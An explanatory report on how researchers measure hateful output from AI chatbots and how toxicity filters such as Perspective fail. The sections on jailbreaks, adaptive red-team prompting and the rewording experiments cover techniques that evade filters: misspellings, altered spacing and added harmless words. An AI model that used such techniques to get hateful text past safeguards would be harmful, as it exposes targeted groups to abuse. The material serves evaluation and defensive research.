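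OpenAI publishes a hate score with many of its new models. The score is the share of replies that do not break the company's policy on hate, in conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, GPT-5.3 Instant and the first two versions of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 1.000, and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.965. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.965.

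The newer models look slightly worse, but the difference may be only one or two replies. Zero, one and two failures in a set of 57 conversations would produce exactly these three scores, although a larger set could too. In September OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra handled challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gave no separate result for hate.

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops industry tests for AI, compares models from different companies with a benchmark called AILuminate. It covers 12 hazards, including hate, which MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines as replies that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". MLCommons says each language has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 secret ones for the official test. Contractors wrote the prompts to imitate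 users with harmful intentions or in a vulnerable state. Several language models judge each reply together, and people check a small share of the verdicts.

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain how MLCommons turns the verdicts into grades. It calculates the percentage of replies that break the rules and divides it by the percentage for a reference system:

relative score = violations by the tested system (%) ÷ violations by the reference system (%)

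MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. A relative score of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", a score between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and 3 or more earns "Poor". "Excellent" requires violations in no more than 0.1% of replies, or 12 in 12,000.

In the first English results, four of the 15 systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got "Very Good". Eight, including GPT-4o, got "Good", two got "Fair" and one got "Poor". Companies have since replaced most of these models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, still describes several frontier models as "Good" or "Very Good".

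These grades cannot be turned into a rate of racist output. The overall grade combines hate with hazards such as weapons and bad financial advice. MLCommons also grades hate separately, but that grade depends on the reference system too, so an unchanged model could drop a grade when small models improve. MLCommons also tuned the judging models to miss as few violations as possible, so they wrongly flag many acceptable replies. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this error largely cancels out in the grades, since the same models judge the reference system.

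Companies can also keep their models out of published results. MLCommons lists a preview of xAI's Grok 3 among the systems missing from its French results because their makers had prohibited benchmarking or asked for their scores to be left out. Those results therefore can't be used to check whether Grok, the chatbot behind many of the best-known incidents, is unusual.

### Answers to antisemitic claims

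Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models, including Grok, in more than 25,000 chats. The chats covered 37 topics in three areas: anti-Jewish claims, anti-Zionist claims and extremism. The researchers used survey questions, open-ended requests, multi-step conversations, document summaries and images, and tried to imitate average users rather than attackers. Both people and AI systems assessed the replies.

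ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) ranked Claude highest, with 80 out of 100. Grok came last with 21, and ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek fell in between, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* reported. The testing began after xAI apologised for the July 2025 posts and changed Grok's instructions. The gap supports the suspicion that Grok handles antisemitism worse than its competitors and does not just fail more visibly.

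A model gains points on the index for recognising a harmful claim and arguing against it, which is different from avoiding toxicity. A bland summary of an antisemitic document loses points even if the model adds no abuse, so Grok's score of 21 does not mean that 79% of its answers were antisemitic. Some replies were plainly abusive. In response to fairly simple requests for video scripts, models wrote lines blaming economic collapses on "Jewish-controlled central banks". The ADL also counts hostility to Zionism as a form of antisemitism in this index, and readers who use another definition would weight the results differently.

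On average, the models did best on survey questions and worst when they summarised documents, where some supplied arguments for a conspiracy theory without indicating that it was harmful. For ADL's earlier study, *Generating Hate*, researchers put 8,600 queries to each of four models, asking how far it agreed with various statements. If survey questions are the easiest format, such a study probably makes models look better than they are in everyday tasks.

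### Other languages and unstated prejudice

Most of these tests are in English. In March 2026 the ADL put eight questions about the Iran war and antisemitism to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, asking each question ten times in English and ten times in Persian. ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports that all four models were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian. One question used a Persian adjective that turns "Jew" into an insult. Gemini consistently identified the term as antisemitic in English, but in Persian it mostly analyzed geopolitics.

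The ADL suggests that the insult is common in everyday Persian and that much less Persian text explains why it is offensive. If so, a model trained to continue Persian text would repeat the usage without comment. The study has no scores, and its method is fairly loose. Researchers machine-translated the Persian replies before comparing them, and a native speaker checked a sample of only 20. The ADL counts 800 replies, but the design it describes would produce 640.

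Larger multilingual tests use prompts like those of 2020. PolygloToxicityPrompts contains 425,000 prompts from real text in 17 languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small version of Meta's Llama, with eight billion parameters, gave toxic replies to 4.75% of the English prompts in this set and 2.31% of those in RTP-LX, another multilingual set. The model had high rates in languages with little training text. The choice of prompts alone doubled the English rate, so neither percentage is a general measure of Llama's toxicity.

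The closest evidence on implicit hate comes from tests of stereotyping. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) asks questions about people in short scenes that do not contain the answer, so the correct response is that it is unknown. One version of the test names a person's group, and the other only hints at it through typical characteristics. All eight downloadable models tested relied on stereotypes more when the group was only hinted at, and their bias scores rose by a median of 0.25. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had the highest score for hinted groups, 0.39, while the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 0.23. Three closed commercial models showed almost no difference between the versions.

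Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that researchers in Israel found popular chatbots tended to associate Jewish people with privilege and dominance and to describe them as less warm. A search for insults would also miss this pattern. Stereotyped answers are not necessarily hate speech, but they show that a model can pass a test for open abuse while still drawing on the associations behind that abuse.

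### Perspective as a measuring instrument

Perspective supplied the scores for RealToxicityPrompts and for much of the research that followed. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. Gehman and colleagues had checked it against their own judgement and found 88% agreement on web documents but only 80% on text written by GPT-2, so it was already less reliable on the kind of text that researchers would use it to evaluate.

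Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time, announced only some of the updates and gave users no way to keep an old version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the same text through Perspective again in 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the ranking of 37 language models changed. Hartmann and colleagues report the fall as a net 49%, but the counts in the paper give 46%.

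The 37 models came from HELM, a public comparison of language models run by researchers at Stanford. Its operators scored each model's output when they added the model and kept the result, so models added earlier had scores from older versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything, 13 models got a different result on the main measure, the share of outputs that were toxic. This led to 24 changes of rank, because a model that moves also displaces others. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly moved, so HELM still separated them from the rest, but the order in the middle depended partly on when each model was added.

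Papers about new ways to reduce toxicity had a similar problem. Developers often scored their own model with the current version of Perspective but copied its rivals' scores from earlier papers. When the same text from one method was rescored only months after the method was published, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A new method could therefore appear to beat a rival by that much only because its text was scored later.

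Circularity is harder to detect than a change of version. It can arise when a developer removes everything Perspective flags from a model's training data, then uses Perspective to grade the model's output. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose that 600 of 1,000 hateful documents are openly abusive and 400 are polite, and that Perspective catches 90% of the abusive ones and 10% of the polite ones.

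| | Openly abusive | Polite | All hateful documents | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 580 |
| After filtering | 60 | 360 | 420 | 90 |

If the model produces hateful text in proportion to what remains in its training data, the real amount falls by 58%. The classifier catches the same shares of the model's output as before, so the measured amount falls by 84%, and the developer reports a much larger reduction than it achieved.

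False positives also distort the result. Perspective tends to flag harmless text about gay people, so a model that avoids the subject gets a better score than one that discusses it normally. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that a measuring tool must be independent of what it evaluates. A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released and reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

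Perspective's closure after 31 December 2026 will make these problems permanent. Nobody will be able to check an old score by running the text again, or score a new model on the same scale. Published results will still be useful for comparing models that researchers scored at the same time with the same version, but comparing a 2021 paper with a 2027 paper will mean very little. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and is offering users no direct help switching to another tool.

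Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Developers of a new classifier can run it on the same text and see where its results differ from Perspective's. The archive has no scores for text that future models will write, and its scores reflect Perspective only as it was when the researchers collected them.

Researchers are switching from Perspective to language models as judges. *TriEval* (2026) gives Perspective's changes between versions as its reason for switching, and borrows the design of its prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset mainly used to test classifiers on implicit hate. A judge that runs on a company's servers can also change without notice. OpenAI warns that scores from its different reports are generally not comparable, because its graders and policies change over time.

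Judges also disagree. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested several moderation systems on 1.3 million generated sentences, some of which included a slur in an otherwise positive statement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful regardless, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. Changing the judge can therefore alter a model's score as much as changing the model. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise downloadable classifiers whose exact version researchers can report.

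### Ordinary use and persistent provocation

Even if every output were judged correctly, benchmarks would not show how often a model produces toxic text in ordinary use, because their developers choose prompts that are likely to cause failures. OpenAI built its challenging set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model that fails on 3.5% of that set could fail extremely rarely in everyday conversations. OpenAI also has a benchmark of more representative prompts from real use, which gives a better estimate of the rate a business would want to know. Outsiders cannot build a benchmark like this for most chatbots because the conversations are private.

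Tests that use representative prompts need very large samples to detect rare toxic replies. If a model gives one toxic reply in 100,000, a service that sends ten million replies a day will send about 100 toxic ones, but a test of 1,000 representative prompts with one reply each would miss the problem 99% of the time. When a test finds no toxic replies in *n*, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. For 1,000 clean replies that is 0.3%, or 30,000 toxic replies a day on the same service. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean replies and a judge that almost never makes a mistake.

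Two newer methods try to estimate rare failures without such large tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that each query in a set would produce a harmful answer. The highest probability rose predictably as they added queries, so they could forecast it for sets up to 1,000 times as large. They tested the method on behaviors such as helping with dangerous chemistry. It should also work for racist replies if the same pattern holds, but they did not establish that it does.

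*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. Researchers make a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful replies often enough to study, and give each one a weight:

weight = P(reply | original model) ÷ P(reply | unsafe model)

A reply that the unsafe model writes one time in ten and the original one time in a million gets a weight of 1/100,000. The average weight, with harmless replies counted as zero, estimates how often the original model would produce a harmful reply. The estimate is poor if the two models fail in different ways, because the unsafe model may never write the kind of abuse the original would. When the researchers sampled the original model repeatedly, many more queries drew a harmful reply than when they sampled it once.

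*GPT-5.6 The System Card*, a commentary on OpenAI's tests, argues that hateful statements obtained by a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, matter little if hateful output is rare in ordinary use. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know what to expect from a chatbot, but less reassuring to the company that runs it, since users of Tay, Grok and the *Fortnite* character sought out offensive output and then published it.

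Tests with fixed prompts also understate what determined users can achieve. AILuminate's official safety test uses single questions and answers, so it cannot measure how a model behaves after 20 hostile messages. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapts to a particular model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies. In a preliminary study they describe, by the testing company PRISM Eval, software revised its prompts according to how the model reacted, and its success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on another, so no fixed list of prompts can test every model equally hard. MLCommons has since added a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, and Stanford HAI reports that every model tested became less safe under such attacks.

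## Experiments that change the wording of abuse to test toxicity filters

People who want to get past a toxicity filter can reword a blocked comment and post it again. Researchers test filters by changing the wording of a text in a known way and comparing the filter's scores before and after. A good filter should still flag the text if the change disguises the words but keeps the abuse, and should let it through if the change removes the abuse but keeps the words.

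### Nine phrases from Perspective's demonstration page

On 23 February 2017 Jigsaw opened a web page where anyone could type a phrase and see its Perspective score. The next day Hosseini and colleagues tested nine sample phrases from the page, all insulting remarks about topics such as climate change and the US election. They wrote two new versions of each. One disguised the insulting words by slightly changing their spelling, punctuation or spacing. The other negated the insult, changing "stupid" to "*not* stupid", for instance.

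| Version | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original insult | 79% | 91% | 85% |
| Disguised, still insulting | 2% | 20% | 14% |
| Negated, no longer insulting | 65% | 84% | 76% |

A different threshold might have fixed either problem alone, but not both. The highest-scoring disguised insult scored 20%, and any threshold low enough to catch it would also have flagged all nine negated sentences. The score depended mostly on whether the text contained a recognisable insulting word, and very little on what the sentence said about anyone.

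The experiment was small, and none of the phrases was racist. The researchers chose changes that worked, and noted that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings of insults. But a change that lowered the score of one phrase usually lowered the score of others containing the same word, which also suggests that the weakness lay in how Perspective handled individual words. Radha Poovendran, the senior researcher, told the University of Washington that developers generally design machine-learning systems for benign settings, but people try to subvert them in real use.

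### Unknown words and diluted scores

A misspelled insult can break into fragments that rarely appeared in the toxic comments used to train a classifier. Many older classifiers instead had a vocabulary of whole words. They split a text at the spaces and replaced every word missing from the vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, so they treated a disguised insult like a rare surname or a typing error. The score then depended on the rest of the sentence and on whether unknown words had been more common in hateful or harmless training examples.

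Harmless words can also dilute a score. A simple classifier gives each word a weight *w*, positive if the word is typical of toxic comments and negative if it is typical of harmless ones, and adds the weights to a starting value *b*:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + …))

Suppose *b* is −2 and an insult has a weight of 4. The total is 2 and the score is 0.88. If the writer adds ten harmless words with a weight of −0.3 each, the total falls to −1 and the score to 0.27, although the insult is still there. People do not judge abuse by adding up the weights of words. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) points out that adding hateful words to an ordinary comment makes it hateful, but adding ordinary words to a hateful comment may not make it less hateful.

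They rebuilt seven published hate speech detectors and applied six kinds of change to the hateful examples in each one's test data. Five detectors worked with whole words and two with short runs of characters. The table gives the F1 score for hate speech, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that catches nothing.

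| Change to the hateful text | Two character-based detectors | Five word-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.43–0.76 |
| Typing errors | 0.55–0.60 | 0.23–0.40 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 |
| Extra spaces | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 |
| Missing spaces | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Common words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |
| Words typical of harmless posts added | 0.47–0.48 | 0.01–0.50 |

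Removing the spaces turns a whole sentence into a single unknown token, so the word-based detectors caught almost nothing. The character-based detectors lost less because most short runs of characters survive a change of spelling or spacing. Adding words, which leaves the original text intact, lowered their scores the most. When Gröndahl and colleagues combined a change of spacing with one harmless word, all five word-based detectors scored 0.01 or less, while the two character-based ones scored 0.52 and 0.55.

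Detectors could also give right answers for bad reasons. One passed 89% of tweets that were offensive but not hateful, because more than 40% of the words in an average tweet of this kind were missing from its vocabulary and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text. The detectors also did badly on unfamiliar data. The six two-class detectors had F1 scores, averaged over both classes, of 0.70 to 0.86 on the kind of data they were trained on, but never more than 0.51 on another dataset. Different designs performed about equally well when the researchers retrained them on the same data, so the choice of training data mattered more than the choice of design.

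### Sentences that share words but not meaning

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of experiment into a standard test, *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate about what moderation systems get wrong, then wrote 3,728 short English test cases in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Eighteen groups contain hate speech, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences with similar wording, such as a statement of love for immigrants that differs by one verb from a statement of hatred. They kept only the cases on which at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the intended label.

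They tested Perspective, Two Hat's commercial filter SiftNinja, and two copies of Google's language model BERT, which they had trained on different collections of labelled tweets. They used Perspective's separate score for attacks on identity, which is closer to hate speech than its general toxicity score. The table shows the percentage of cases that each system classified correctly.

| Type of sentence | Perspective | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | SiftNinja |
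|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly stated hatred of a group | 98.6 | 88.6 | 90.7 | 7.9 |
| Hate with numbers in place of letters | 68.2 | 48.0 | 43.9 | 16.2 |
| Harmless swearing | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 84.1 | 20.6 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| Praise of a group | 54.0 | 21.7 | 52.9 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate | 3.8 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 96.2 |
| Criticism of hate speech that quotes it | 15.6 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 79.8 |
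| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
| *All hateful cases* | 89.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 9.0 |
| *All harmless cases* | 48.2 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 86.6 |

Perspective correctly classified only five of the 133 negated sentences, such as those saying that nobody in a group deserves to die. It also flagged most sentences that quoted hate speech to object to it, and most reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection. A platform that acted on these scores would punish people for answering abuse. SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences only because it flagged few sentences of any kind.

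Perspective let through 98% of harmless swearing, so it did more than match words against a list. It had learned some of the contexts in which a swear word is harmless, but not how negation changes the meaning of a hateful phrase.

Overall accuracy doesn't show most of this. Hate speech makes up 69% of the cases, so a program that flagged everything would be right 69% of the time. Perspective was right 77% of the time. The two BERT models scored 63% and 60%, which is worse than flagging everything.

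*HateCheck* covers only English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten other languages but left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them.

### Identity words and dialect

Two BERT models had the same design, but one flagged about four in five neutral mentions of a group and the other flagged about two in five. The difference must come largely from their training data.

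Researchers have often collected training data by searching for posts with abusive keywords, which leaves out most everyday mentions of the groups under attack. This can strengthen the link between identity words and abuse. In Social Bias Frames, a collection of labelled social media posts, more than 93% of mentions of Jewish people are toxic, according to *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022). A classifier that flagged every such mention would be right more than 93% of the time on those mentions. Training for accuracy therefore encourages this shortcut, and false positives become common only when the classifier is used on ordinary conversation.

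Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, found that commercial moderation services also frequently relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. In one test, Google's Natural Language service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

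Dialect can have the same effect as an identity word. If raters more often call posts in African-American English offensive, a classifier learns to associate features of the dialect with abuse. In their review of research on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues report this bias in academic classifiers as well. They also report that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but its English equivalent 0.97. A filter can therefore block a group's ordinary speech while missing abuse in that group's own language.

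Outsiders can measure these differences but not fully explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who its raters were. They cannot tell whether the over-flagging of a dialect came from the raters, their instructions or the selection of text.

### Hate without a keyword

Implicit hate causes the opposite error. Hartvigsen and colleagues quote a sentence saying that a group has been bred to be good at sport and entertainment but not much else. Nearly every word in it is common in harmless text, so a classifier that relies on keywords misses it. Implicit hate is also hard to find with a keyword search, so the usual training datasets contain too little of it.

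Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them intended to be hateful and half harmless. They showed the model examples of either hateful or harmless statements and had it write more of the same kind. Only 1.8% of the resulting statements contain a slur or swear word. Each group has about as many harmless statements as hateful ones, so a filter that flags every mention of a group would do no better than chance.

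Most of the labels record what the researchers intended, not how readers judged the statements. When people rated a sample of the ordinary output, they agreed with 95% of the harmless labels but only 68% of the hateful ones. For statements generated to mislead a classifier, they agreed with 40% of the hateful labels. A filter that lets through a statement labelled hateful in the full set may therefore be right.

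*Lost in Moderation* avoided much of this problem by using about 7,800 statements that human labellers had classified unanimously. It also tested the services on Civil Comments, where abuse is mostly overt. Half of each test set was hateful or toxic.

| Service | Implicit hate missed (ToxiGen) | Harmless text flagged (ToxiGen) | Toxic text missed (Civil Comments) | Harmless text flagged (Civil Comments) |
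|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 2% | 58% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 28% | 20% |
| OpenAI | about 54% | 6% | 26% | 17% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 21% | 3% |

The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33%, but the 70.3% accuracy in the same row implies a miss rate of about 54%.

All five services missed much more of the implicit hate. Perspective's figures probably overstate the gap, because Jigsaw labelled Civil Comments and built Perspective around the same idea of toxicity. The threshold also caused some of the misses. Perspective had an AUC of 0.83 on ToxiGen, so a hateful statement usually scored higher than a harmless one, even though most hateful statements stayed below the threshold. Perspective flagged only 1% of harmless statements, so an operator worried about implicit hate would have had room to lower the threshold. Perspective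 also missed 55% of the human-written hateful posts from Social Bias Frames, so the problem is not limited to machine-written text.

Perspective did worse on SASS, a smaller benchmark, but this result is weaker evidence. For *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote 250 sentences in ten categories, including stereotyping, sexual harassment, sarcasm and blackmail, and rated their toxicity themselves. Perspective caught 5% of the sentences they considered toxic and had an F1 score of 0.08. GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained as a filter, scored 0.61 when given a few examples.

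For each category, the researchers tested 15 of the 25 sentences on Perspective while writing them, and kept toxic ones only if Perspective scored them below 0.5. This made a very low result for Perspective almost certain. When Piedras and colleagues compared GPT-3 and Perspective on 1,000 tweets from an existing hate speech benchmark, GPT-3's lead shrank to 0.52 against 0.48. That is a fairer estimate of the difference, though it covers only hate speech, not the full range of SASS.

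SASS also contains 18 harmless sentences with swear words, and Perspective rated all of them toxic. It succeeded with 98% of the harmless swearing in *HateCheck*, but that test used its score for attacks on identity, while SASS used its score for general toxicity. An operator who wants to stop racism without blocking harmless swearing would have done better with the identity score.

### Newer filters on old problems

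Researchers have repeated some of these experiments on later versions of Perspective. Spelling became much less of a problem, but negation did not.

| Test of Perspective | Disguised abuse | Negated abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues, February 2017 | 0 of 9 phrases scored above 50% | 0 of 9 phrases scored below 50% |
| Gröndahl and colleagues, 2018 | 8 of the same 9 scored above 50% | Not tested |
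| *HateCheck*, December 2020 | 68–89% correct, depending on the change | 4% correct |
| Alexiou and Mertoguno, published February 2026 | Not tested | 0.3% correct |

By 2018, Perspective gave scores of 38–94% to the disguised phrases that had scored 2–20% the year before. But altering the spacing and adding one harmless word together brought all nine phrases below 40%, the level under which Perspective then labelled a comment unlikely to be toxic. In Jigsaw's own tests, its later byte-based model handled disguised text better than every other system compared.

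The last row of the table needs more caution. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, inserted "not" before the most toxic words in 800 comments and counted Perspective as correct if it scored the result below 0.5. It was correct for about one comment in 400, or 0.3%. But they chose which words to negate partly by Perspective's scores, and some comments contained other abusive words that they did not negate. A comment can also remain obscene after an obscenity is negated. Many readers would probably also have considered some of these sentences toxic, so 0.3% exaggerates the failure.

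The tests may also date from as early as 2022, because the paper appeared in 2026 but its web references are from that year. Perspective is about to close, so there is little time left to repeat the tests. The finding is still consistent with earlier ones. One of the negated sentences from 2017, which had scored 73%, scored 80% in the new study.

Alexiou and Mertoguno also tried a correction that splits a comment into segments, reverses the toxicity score of any segment in which a toxic phrase is negated, and averages the results. The best versions passed 82–87% of the negated comments. But every comment in the main test was negated and counted as harmless, so a rule that passed any text containing "not" would have scored 100%, and the test did not measure how much real abuse the correction would let through. They also argue that negation is fundamentally difficult for machine learning, but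 they tested only Perspective and two smaller models of their own, not a modern language model.

Language models are now replacing classifiers like Perspective, and they could in principle use the whole sentence and a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared four general language models, four models built for moderation, and Perspective on the same 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory.

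The researchers measured agreement with the community's majority verdict by Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all three slurs, the systems ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the anti-Black slur, nearly every value was negative. Perspective was among the weaker systems, but being built for moderation did not guarantee a better result. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers had designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

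About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so answering "reclaimed" every time would have given 59% accuracy. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that figure, and only when the prompt explicitly defined reclaimed and derogatory uses. Definitions made two other models worse. Telling Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is allowed raised its F1 score for reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64, but also lowered its toxicity scores for derogatory posts. Chance and Chang conclude that the gain came mostly from greater leniency and that the change could let more real abuse through.

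The task was harder for the systems than for the raters because the raters were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. A filter given only an isolated post lacks that information. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 also date from 2024 and were old by November 2026, so newer models may do better. The audit does show that replacing a classifier with a language model did not by itself solve the problem of a word whose meaning depends on the speaker. It did not test altered spelling, so it cannot be used to judge whether language models read disguised words better than Perspective does.

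### How often users disguise abuse

None of these experiments measured how often people try to get past a filter, because researchers made all the changes themselves. The effect on a platform depends heavily on that number. If *a* is the share of abusive posts that are disguised, then:

overall miss rate = (1 − *a*) × miss rate for plain abuse + *a* × miss rate for disguised abuse

Suppose a filter misses 20% of plain abuse and 90% of disguised abuse. If 1% of abusive posts are disguised, it misses 20.7% overall, and its weakness against disguised abuse hardly matters. If 30% are disguised, it misses 41%. The share of disguised posts probably also changes over time, since users have little reason to disguise abuse until a filter starts blocking it.

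Disguising abuse works only if readers can still understand it, but Gröndahl and colleagues did not report testing their altered posts on readers. They relied on earlier research into how people read scrambled words and number substitutions. Some of the changes that got past a detector may have made the abuse slower to read and less hurtful. The experiments also tested a classifier alone, whereas many platforms have moderators and let users report posts. Disguised abuse that passes the filter may still be removed later, after some people have seen it.

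Röttger and colleagues warn that passing one of their tests shows only that a filter lacks one particular weakness. Their test sentences average nine words and have no surrounding conversation, so a filter could classify them all correctly and still misjudge a sarcastic reply or a sentence that is abusive only as an answer to an earlier post.

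## Audits of hate-speech moderation on live platforms

Most posts on a live platform look nothing like the test sentences researchers write to expose a filter's weaknesses, and very few are hateful. To find out how well filters work on real posts, some researchers have labelled random samples of them. Others have sent large collections of text to the moderation services that platforms buy. Regulators can also demand figures from the platforms.

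### Why good test results do not carry over

Suppose a filter catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test set of 5,000 hateful and 5,000 harmless posts, it catches 4,500 and wrongly flags 250, so about 95% of its flags are right. A platform then runs the same filter on a million posts, 1% of which are hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
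| Hateful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags are right, or about 15%. The filter makes errors at the same rates as before, but it now meets 99 harmless posts for every hateful one. In general:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

For half of its flags to be right at the same recall, the filter would have to cut the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags from 5% to 0.9%. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because the filter classifies 95% of the million posts correctly, but a filter that flagged nothing would get 99% right.

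Error rates on real posts can also differ from those on test sentences. Some posts, such as photo captions and football scores, are easier to classify than a harmless sentence that a researcher wrote to resemble hate. Others are harder because they include swearing, quotations or replies that make no sense without the previous message. Measuring the overall effect requires a sample of real traffic.

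### A random sample of one day on Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from an archive of all the tweets, about 375 million, posted on Twitter (now X) in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After dropping retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four countries whose users mostly tweet in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was used. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets.

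On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share was 0.4% in English and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. In a UNESCO survey, two thirds of social media users said they often encountered hate speech. Recommendation algorithms may amplify it, as Tonneau and colleagues suggest, but the two findings are compatible even without amplification. At a rate of 0.7%, a person who reads 100 random posts has about an even chance of seeing at least one hateful post.

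The researchers tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity and up to five of the most downloaded open classifiers for each language. They also asked two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, to judge whether each tweet was hateful. They measured performance by average precision, which is calculated by ranking all posts from the highest score to the lowest, noting the precision at each hateful post, and averaging those values. If the only three hateful posts are in 1st, 4th and 10th place, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) ÷ 3, or 60%.

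Average precision across all models and samples was 87.2% on *HateCheck*'s purpose-written sentences, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. The table gives Perspective's results by language, with Llama's for comparison.

| Language | Perspective, *HateCheck* | Perspective, academic datasets | Perspective, random tweets | Llama 3.1, random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% | 4.6% |
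| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% | 7.3% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% | 5.8% |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% | 7.2% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% | 2.2% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Indonesian | Not covered | 65.5% | 11.1% | 2.5% |
| Turkish (not officially supported by Perspective) | Not covered | 31.4% | 6.5% | 2.9% |

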